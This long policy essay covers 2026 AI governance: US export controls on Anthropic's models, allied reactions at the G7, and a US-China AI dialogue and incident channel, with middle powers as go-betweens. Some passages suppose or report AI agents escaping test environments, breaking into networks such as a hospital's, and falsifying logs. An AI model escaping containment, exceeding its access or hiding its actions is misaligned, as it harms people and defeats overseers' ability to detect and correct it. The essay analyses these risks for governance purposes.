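A cloud service fits this scheme badly. When someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the model processes it on a server and sends back an answer. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, stay on the server, so the user benefits from the model without possessing it. Reddie points out that frontier developers typically keep their weights in the United States, and that only access to the capability crosses the border. The experts in the Reuters report said that export regulations do not control this kind of remote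 access, which raised doubts about whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order.

The government's best reply is that using a model can amount to receiving controlled knowledge. An answer explaining how to attack a power station could be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as a blueprint. But the order covered every answer, including help with a recipe or a school essay. The deemed-export rule fits better when a foreign employee can inspect the model's weights, which are much closer to the technology than its answers are. Anthropic complied, and the legal question was still open when Commerce withdrew the controls.

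The order was easier to enforce than to justify in law. Solicitors Journal (2026) compares it with the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the software was freely available worldwide. By contrast, a developer that runs its model as a service can refuse users, and most people could not run a stolen copy because frontier models need hardware on the scale of a data centre. The journal warns that this advantage may shrink as downloadable models improve.

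### How Commerce relaxed the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June and were in contact with them almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Reddie describes the recipients as major American companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 remained in place. A British engineer at an approved American company could now use Mythos 5, but Anthropic still needed a licence to supply it to a British hospital.

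Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

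As reported, none of these commitments requires Anthropic to inform another government when someone misuses a model in that government's territory. The settlement also did not end American control over releases. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. An executive order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary system under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to thirty days before releasing it to trusted partners.

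### ENISA and European researchers

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was trying to get access to Mythos when the order arrived. The model was good at finding software flaws, which made it useful for defending European networks and for judging what attackers might soon be able to do. Anthropic, which had chosen the model's first testers itself, offered the agency access after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May.

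An ENISA official confirmed in Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that the agency had not yet started using the model, and Agence Europe reported in early June that the two sides were still agreeing the conditions for secure access. ENISA therefore lost the prospect of access rather than access itself, although the summary of Constantin's article says the order "cut off" the agency. ENISA went ahead with a meeting with Anthropic planned for 18 June, but the company now had to reconcile its offer with an American prohibition, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* explains.

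ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the order complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Washington eased the restrictions. The order probably explains only part of the delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the type and scope of access. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release that month, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the UK institute, which had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

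European researchers who used Fable 5 lost access for nearly three weeks, along with every other customer. The ban applied to Anthropic's European employees by nationality, so a German engineer in San Francisco could not use a model she might have helped build. These employees regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June under the second letter, while researchers at European universities did not regain Fable 5 until July.

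### What the allies asked for at Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. Lutnick and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also attended. French president Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that the United States recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). He argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also appealed to mutual interest.

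The best-known proposal was to give "trusted partners" access to American models despite the restrictions. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that national representatives had raised it mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner, and that the partners could be countries or companies (Reuters account in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with allies and was addressing security concerns about the model.

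This is good evidence that the leaders discussed such a scheme, but not that they adopted one. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, and asks a group of cybersecurity experts to share information about frontier models. It does not mention foreign access. In his closing remarks, published as *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron said that the leaders had agreed to build a platform through which democracies would set common standards and cooperate on security. Such a platform would not guarantee anyone access to a model. Ministers were to finalise the work on it in September.

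Nine days after the summit, Lutnick's second letter applied the phrase "trusted partners" to the mainly American organisations in its annex. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that a trusted-partner scheme would rank allies in tiers, with Washington setting the conditions for each. According to The National (2026), Europeans were already lobbying to be counted as trusted, which suggests that they expected to apply for access rather than decide who received it.

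The summit's agenda also limited what the allies could ask for. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) says that France kept broad digital governance off the agenda to avoid a clash with Trump. The summit failed to address public guardrails on AI or countries' wish for sovereignty over the digital products they use. The article suggests that France could have published separate declarations without American support. A declaration on access to Mythos would have had little effect, however, because only Washington could lift the order.

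### Control by the home state

As the company's home state, the United States could act faster than anyone else. Lutnick's letter arrived in the late afternoon and the models were offline that night. A foreign regulator could have closed its own market but could not have stopped use elsewhere. The United States also had information that most other governments lacked, because it had tested Fable 5 before release and received Amazon's warning. Its legal authority over the company's executives and staff made its threat of prosecution credible.

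Outsiders can also benefit from this power. If the weakness had been as serious as officials feared, the shutdown would have protected hospitals in Lisbon as well as Chicago. Seven governments might have taken weeks to agree on the same step. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

However, the worldwide protection was largely accidental. The order barred foreigners but not Americans, so an American criminal could legally have kept using a model that a British bank could not use to defend itself. Nationality is relevant if the danger is foreign military intelligence, but banning every foreigner is a crude way to stop Chinese and Russian agencies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found it absurd that the same government favoured selling advanced chips to China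 while barring Britons from the best American models. The information was also less conclusive than such a quick decision implied. If the account of prior approval is correct, officials reversed their judgement within three days.

Foreign users had even less protection than Anthropic. The company received a letter explaining how to apply for a licence, and it could negotiate with the officials who sent it. Its customers abroad had no warning, no hearing and no apparent way to appeal. Their contracts probably helped them little. Solicitors Journal notes that AI companies' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the provider's control, so the provider does not have to supply the service, but the customer usually still has to pay.

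An emergency can justify acting without notice, because a warning might encourage attackers to exploit a weakness while they still can, but it does not justify excluding affected users for all of the next eighteen days. Commerce could have invited hospitals, banks and allied cybersecurity agencies to apply for temporary exemptions while keeping the final decision.

### The role of allied governments

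The Commerce Department was the principal in the order because it imposed the rule and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic became a second principal when the two negotiated over commitments, because it could refuse to make them, though refusing might have left its best models restricted indefinitely. Amazon was an auxiliary that supplied the information that prompted the decision.

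Macron came closest to mediating. He discussed with Amodei how to restore access and led the talks among the leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). But Anthropic and Commerce were already talking almost every day and did not need a go-between. Macron was also mainly making his own request, for European access. The reported terms of the two later letters do not show that the allies influenced the result. Lutnick attributed the relaxation to Anthropic's cooperation and a new assessment of the risks. The commercial argument may have had some influence in private, since American companies stood to lose foreign customers.

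The allies were not on their way to becoming principals either, at least over this rule. They would have needed an agreement that the United States could not change without their consent, but under the reported "trusted partners" scheme it would still have chosen the partners. The EU's powers over access to its own market do not cancel an American export order. At Évian the allied governments were therefore affected outsiders, though they had much better access to the decision-makers than ordinary users did.

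They could have been more useful in a supporting role. The UK institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards, so Commerce could have asked it to check whether the reported weakness gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. That would have brought independent evidence into the dispute between the government and the company without slowing the first shutdown. Allies could also fairly claim prompt notice and a chance to object, but not a veto, before an emergency order became a lasting one.

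### Europe's dependence on American models

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI sovereignty. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Newsday that losing access to advanced models could leave Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position". Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down.

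The European Commission had published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act in June, before the order. According to Solicitors Journal, the proposal would support AI research, especially in cybersecurity, expand data-centre capacity in the EU, and steer public purchasing towards European cloud providers. The money would come from existing EU programmes, national governments and private investors. The journal doubts whether the EU can create a thriving industry through laws and subsidies this late.

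More data centres would not by themselves have kept Fable 5 running. The order applied to the model wherever it was and required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it. A server in Marseille running an American model would have needed the same permission as one in Virginia serving French users. European computing capacity helps only if Europe also has a model it can legally run without American approval. Al Majalla points out that even the data centres would probably depend on American chips.

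A European developer such as Mistral could supply such a model, as could any developer that publishes its model's weights, since a government cannot practically recall every downloaded copy. Among downloadable models, Solicitors Journal singles out DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, as improving quickly, though they often trail the leading closed models by several months. An older model that nobody can switch off would be an adequate backup for many businesses, but less so for ENISA, which needs to test the strongest systems because attackers may soon have similar ones.

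European governments are likely to keep seeking access to American models while they pay for alternatives. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes the G7's other members as pursuing both aims at once and does not settle whether they can do so for long. The two aims partly support each other, since a country with a usable substitute loses less when Washington refuses a request. But money spent on a weaker domestic model cannot go to other defences, and smaller countries may get more protection from shared European capacity than from a national model.

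## The United States–China talks and incident channel

The US government could shut down Anthropic's models in an evening, but it has no such authority over DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. China's government likewise has no such authority over American developers. Each of the two main home states is therefore an outsider to the other's companies. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both were principals in this agreement, because they negotiated it directly and it needed the consent of both, while no third government had a vote.

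### From Geneva to New York

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, National Security Council and State Department officials led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Americans as treating the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks.

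According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two sides agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of talks. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and when Asia Society reviewed the record in 2026, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

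President Trump revived the idea when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" intended particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Relations were tense. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI company. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Beijing's Tsinghua University, suggested discussing chip export disputes in separate meetings.

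Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. By then China wanted technical rather than political talks, which suggests that its aims had moved closer to those of the United States in 2024.

Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng finally met in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the AI discussions as part of trade consultations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security.

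### The September texts

Each government then published its own account of the leaders' agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and China's cabinet, the State Council. The two passages on AI match almost sentence for sentence. Both provide for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the further exchange would take place "by November", while the State Council said "in November".

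The two governments differ visibly over the forum's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing never confirmed this. Its Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

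Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. By that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a power company. The new term could be a harmless quirk of translation, since the White House plainly uses it for the same technology, but the governments can avoid the problem by defining an incident, which they did not do in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

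The United States and China disagree about where the dialogue should lead. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

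### Promises made aloud in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the next meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks, in which he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue would also help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging test methods went further than the September texts, but Bessent was describing only what the US side expected.

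Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not list this among the points the two sides agreed on, and it mentions neither the incident channel nor the exchange promised for November.

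The larger claims came from American officials the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders could have recorded the agreement in the joint declaration they issued with Russian president Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, but that declaration dealt with nuclear war and proliferation, according to the summary in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

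Bessent also gave two versions of the military understanding in the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" begins without a human. If a general ordered an attack by a thousand drones and the drones then chose their own targets, the general's order would satisfy the second rule, but the drones' choices would break the first.

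Even the stricter version would not specify how much the human has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within five seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would implement the understanding or monitor compliance.

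Bessent was in a position to know what the leaders had discussed, and his account is consistent with Xi's remark about human control, so it is reasonable to believe that the subject came up and nobody objected. But until Beijing confirms the terms, the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement of 2024, which both governments acknowledged. At the start of December, the dialogue and the channel were the only parts of the 2026 talks on AI that both governments had put in writing. The presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

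### What the channel needs in order to work

Before either government can warn the other about an AI incident, somebody has to tell it that the incident happened. A government may not know, for example, that a company's AI agent has left its test environment. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but the comparison is misleading in this respect, because a president who ordered a missile launch would know about it.

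Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The commitments Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June fall short of this because they bind only one company and reportedly cover malicious activity rather than a model's own misbehaviour. Even if all major AI companies had to report serious incidents, they could not report those they failed to notice.

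The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The experts VOA interviewed differ on where it might lie. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would alert the governments to a break-in before it did much damage, but it might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them closely. Chan's would produce few notices, and some would come too late to prevent the harm.

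Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters for a warning system because a government will readily explain an accident but has no reason to announce its own attack. She adds that both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The channel also needs people who can understand the messages. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. They would need to know each other beforehand, because a stranger's claim that an attack was accidental is hard to judge quickly. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body informed by the two countries' military talks on maritime safety. They conclude from the record of such mechanisms that Washington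 and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both see some value in it.

Finally, the governments need rules about sensitive information, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on them. A useful warning may have to name the software flaw that an agent exploited, and the recipient could then use that flaw against someone else. The warning may also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, which each government would like to know about the other's companies. If the recipient can use a warning to justify sanctions, the sender will be tempted to withhold it.

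### A hypothetical incident

In a hypothetical incident, a developer in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent on a copy of a hospital's computer network. The agent escapes onto the internet and mistakes a real hospital group in Ohio for part of the test. It locks the group's appointment and laboratory systems, and ambulances have to take patients elsewhere.

Without a channel, American investigators would see an attack on a hospital coming from Chinese servers. The agent may have falsified its logs, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did in the Hugging Face attack. Investigators could easily suspect the Chinese state, and officials might order a retaliatory cyberattack before anyone in Hangzhou noticed the escape. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Sun works, warns that two governments that already distrust each other could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

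With a working channel, the developer's engineers find the escape and call their regulator within an hour, because Chinese law requires it. The regulator sees that a hospital has lost essential systems, which meets the agreed threshold in both Triolo's and Chan's versions. Its duty officer sends Washington a short notice with the time of the escape, the network addresses the agent is using, the task it was given and the steps that will stop it. The notice omits the model's weights and training methods, which are not needed to restore the hospital.

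An American technician compares the addresses with the hospital's records, finds that they match and blocks them. The hospital restores its systems, and the American side asks whether the agent entered any other network. A fuller report follows a few days later, under an agreement that neither government will publish it without the other's consent.

The technician can confirm that the addresses are right and that the stopping procedure works, but not that the escape was an accident, because a state that wanted to attack a hospital could send the same notice afterwards as cover. The warning is still useful because it stops the damage and gives officials an explanation to test before they retaliate. The process would fail earlier, unseen by officials in Washington, if the developer never noticed the escape or if the regulator waited a week for political approval.

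### The case for leaving others out

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the major frontier AI companies and need only two signatures. Trump described the two countries as the only leading players, which is roughly true of who builds the systems.

A small membership also suits warnings, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A government that had to notify fifty others would probably tell them less. If a bilateral warning prevents two nuclear powers from misreading an accident, it also helps people who never hear of it.

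The United States and China took four months to get from the Beijing summit to their first talks, and two months after agreeing to the channel they had announced no threshold. No third country held them up, so their record weakens the argument for bilateral talks on the grounds that two parties can move fast. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

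Others see the same rivalry behind the talks. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute in Taiwan, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal was to drag things out and keep talking. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

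Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* explains why a promise to slow development would be harder still. Many people in Washington say the United States could regulate the pace of its own progress once it was far enough ahead of China, but nobody Qian asked could say how far that was. Their implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. If so, no benchmark result will ever meet the condition for restraint.

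### Rules that suit two governments

The main objection is that two powerful governments may agree on rules that suit only themselves. The trigger Triolo considers likely for the incident channel covers break-ins "in either country". An American AI agent that broke into a computer in Canberra would not trigger the channel, so Australia, which learned late about the breach of its Medicare portal, would be no better informed.

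A rule restricting access to models could do more harm. Bessent wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and the simplest way to do that is to stop developers from publishing model weights. The United States and China could cope with such a rule because they have their own frontier companies. A university in Nairobi that builds on downloaded Chinese models might lose its best tools without having had any say in the decision. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which gives it an interest in resisting such a rule for now. Other countries would lose that protection if China's interests changed.

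Trump's statements suggest that he would exclude others from making the rules. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and two days later he welcomed guardrails agreed by "the two of us". These positions are compatible if he objects to who makes the rules rather than to rules themselves. China's support for the UN gives no third country a vote in the bilateral dialogue, although it sounds more inclusive than Trump's position.

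The other difficulty is verification, because neither government can easily check what happens inside the other's laboratories or command posts. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a human approved a target or whether a company tested its model before release. A government that receives a warning can check parts of it, as in the Ohio example, but cannot count the warnings the other side withheld.

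The United States and China have good reason to begin with promises that need little checking. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a shared understanding of the risks and an exchange of safety practices, and leaving red lines and limits on releases until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. If China shares a method for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, American scientists can try it on their own models without having to trust China. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit".

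### The companies' place in the talks

The developers hold much of the information that such a system would need, which raises the question of how much they should influence it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research institute in Beijing, argues that leading firms should not steer AI governance. American companies have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so a Chinese official could hardly accept his company as a neutral adviser on joint rules.

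CICIR's position is strongest on the reporting threshold. A developer that has to report its own failures will usually prefer a high threshold, because every notice is embarrassing and may bring an investigation. But excluding companies altogether would be a mistake, since only the developer in Hangzhou could have said quickly what its agent was trying to do and how to stop it. Companies can supply those facts as auxiliaries, under a legal duty to report, while the governments decide what has to be reported and to whom.

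Other states have a weaker claim to a vote on the channel than on rules about releases or access, because a promise by two governments to warn each other places little burden on outsiders. Third countries may still help broker a definition if the two governments cannot agree on one. The more urgent change is to require whichever government learns of an incident to also warn any third country whose systems the agent has entered. Washington and Beijing could add that rule without giving up any control over their agreement.

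## Singapore, South Korea, India and the summit hosts as go-betweens

The United States and China agreed on their incident channel without a go-between, but several other states have good connections with both and would benefit if the two agreed on more. These states could carry proposals, suggest wording or vouch for what each side says, but they would be useful only if both powers believed them. Since 2023, third states have done far more hosting than mediating.

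### Tran's theory of technological swing states

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) sets out a theory of how third states could mediate as "technological swing states". These states have real technical and political capacity and deal with both powers, but cannot force rules on anyone. The term comes from American elections, where a swing state matters because neither party can count on winning it.

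The theory starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how large AI models work. A model produces its answers using billions of numerical values, and even someone with all of them may be unable to explain a particular answer. Existing tools mostly construct explanations afterwards, and two tools can produce contradictory explanations of the same output. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and governments treat the details of models as security matters. All this makes it even harder for Washington and Beijing to check each other's promises.

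Tran argues that authority then shifts to institutions that certify, audit and document. Drug regulators faced a similar problem and approved medicines without insisting on knowing exactly how they worked, because clinical trials, phased approvals and monitoring after sale gave enough evidence to decide. If two rivals need such evidence about each other's AI, a third state that both trust could supply it. That state could also show how their rules correspond, for example that a safety test required in China serves the same purpose as an American one.

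Certifying a model is an auxiliary's job, while translating between rules is closer to a mediator's. Singapore would need access to a Chinese model to certify it for American officials, and the developer or Beijing could refuse, whereas suggesting a compromise between two sets of rules would only require both governments to read its draft. A certifier would also face the problem that created the demand for it, because a laboratory in Singapore cannot examine the inside of a model any better than one in California can. Singapore could certify how the model behaved in tests but could not guarantee how it would behave elsewhere.

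### South Korea: delay and hedging

Tran matches each of three strategies to a country. South Korea's is "delay and hedging", putting off an irreversible choice between the powers while keeping up relations with both.

South Korea is the world's second-largest semiconductor producer and makes most of the world's memory chips. In 2024 it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China, although the United States is its main military ally. US restrictions on exports of chip-making equipment to China, introduced in 2022 and tightened in 2023, put the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix at risk. Seoul obtained waivers that let the companies keep supplying those factories with American equipment without a licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to plan investments worth billions of dollars, but the US executive could revoke them, and in mid-2025 the Trump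 administration signalled that it might.

Tran says that Seoul responded to the threat to the waivers by hedging more, and cites its top-tier status under an American framework for chip exports, a national investment fund of 100 trillion won and a new AI law. But the framework and the law date from early 2025, before the threat, so they are poor evidence of a response to it.

A bigger problem for the theory is that South Korea was bargaining for its own factories. It didn't carry an offer from Washington to Beijing or help them agree on a rule. Hedging kept it on working terms with both, which a mediator needs, but the waivers show its value as a supplier rather than any skill at bringing others together.

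Hedging between the United States and China is also becoming harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts South Korea among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington adopted that policy, a state that joined a Chinese-led forum to keep a channel open to Beijing could lose its place in Pax Silica, which would leave Washington with fewer possible go-betweens.

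### Singapore: selective alignment

Singapore practises "selective alignment", cooperating with each power on particular tasks without joining either camp. This is easier for Singapore than it would be for South Korea, because Singapore's strengths are undersea cables, data centres and rule-writing, while South Korea has factories that take years to move. In 2019 Singapore issued a Model AI Governance Framework, which industry groups have used as a template. Its rules connect the OECD's ethical principles, international technical standards and the data-protection rules of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Much of the region's data passes through Singapore, so Tran expects its certificates and audits to carry authority there.

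However, influence over neighbours falls short of mediation between the United States and China. Tran gives no example of either country relying on a Singaporean certificate for the other's models.

The Singapore Consensus, which Tran does not discuss, comes closer. In April 2025 the Singaporean government brought together more than a hundred researchers from eleven countries, including some from leading American laboratories and Chinese universities. They agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of a system after its release. Such research can benefit every developer without giving any one of them much advantage, which probably explains why American and Chinese scientists could agree on it while their governments were fighting over chips.

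Singapore hosted the meeting and helped organise the work, a mostly supporting role. The researchers signed as individuals and did not negotiate for their governments. The list of research questions doesn't oblige anyone to test a model or delay its release, but it gives officials subjects on which experts from both countries have already found common ground.

### India: normative intermediation

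Tran's third strategy, "normative intermediation", means changing how other states describe a problem so that they are readier to agree. India is well placed to try it because it works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a security grouping, and speaks for many developing countries in larger forums. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, it used its control of the agenda to move the AI discussion away from precaution and security and towards development and inclusion. According to Tran, similar language appeared in later negotiations.

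Tran, writing before India's AI summit of February 2026, predicted that it would extend this influence, and to some extent it did. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has seven headings, which the organisers called "chakras": human capital, social access, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources and economic growth. Only the heading on trustworthiness deals directly with safety. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration.

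India succeeded in shifting the discussion to wider access to AI, but changing the subject helps two rivals only if the new subject still includes their dispute. Lord Carrington's formula for Rhodesia covered the main demands of both sides. Governments that all favour wider access to AI still haven't settled when to report an escaped agent or who may inspect a laboratory. India's approach may suit developing countries better, since they often came to ask for access, and in winning attention for it India acted more as their advocate than as a mediator.

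### What three chosen cases can support

Tran picked three countries that suit the theory, each illustrating a different strategy, but did not compare them with a country of similar capacity that tried to broker an agreement and failed. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of South Korea's chip industry or Singapore's wealth.

Tran acknowledges that the study is selective and exploratory and does not offer a complete causal theory. Tran also does not settle whether the three governments pursued these strategies deliberately. Leaving this open is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any slow decision could then count as hedging. Tran also admits giving little attention to the EU and to companies. The lack of attention to companies is the more serious gap for certification, because they own the models that a swing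 state would have to examine.

The three cases are good evidence that middle powers can maintain relations with both Washington and Beijing and get some of what they want. To count as mediation, a case would need to include something more specific, such as either government changing its position on a frontier AI rule after a third state made a proposal or gave an assurance, and none of the three does.

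### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits give third states their best opportunity to act as go-betweens, because they bring American and Chinese officials together in person and give them a text to sign. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the summit's declaration. They affirmed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) quotes China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, as ready to help build an international "governance framework".

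The Bletchley Declaration was a diplomatic success for Britain because both the United States and China accepted its wording a year after the first American chip controls. It imposed no duties, and its practical results came from work that Britain organised around it. In a statement to Parliament, the government listed the creation of its AI Safety Institute and the commissioning of a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

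South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration; China was not among them. At the ministers' meeting the next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that included plans to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. China took part in that meeting but did not sign, despite its heavy trade with South Korea, and its reasons remain unclear. The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies.

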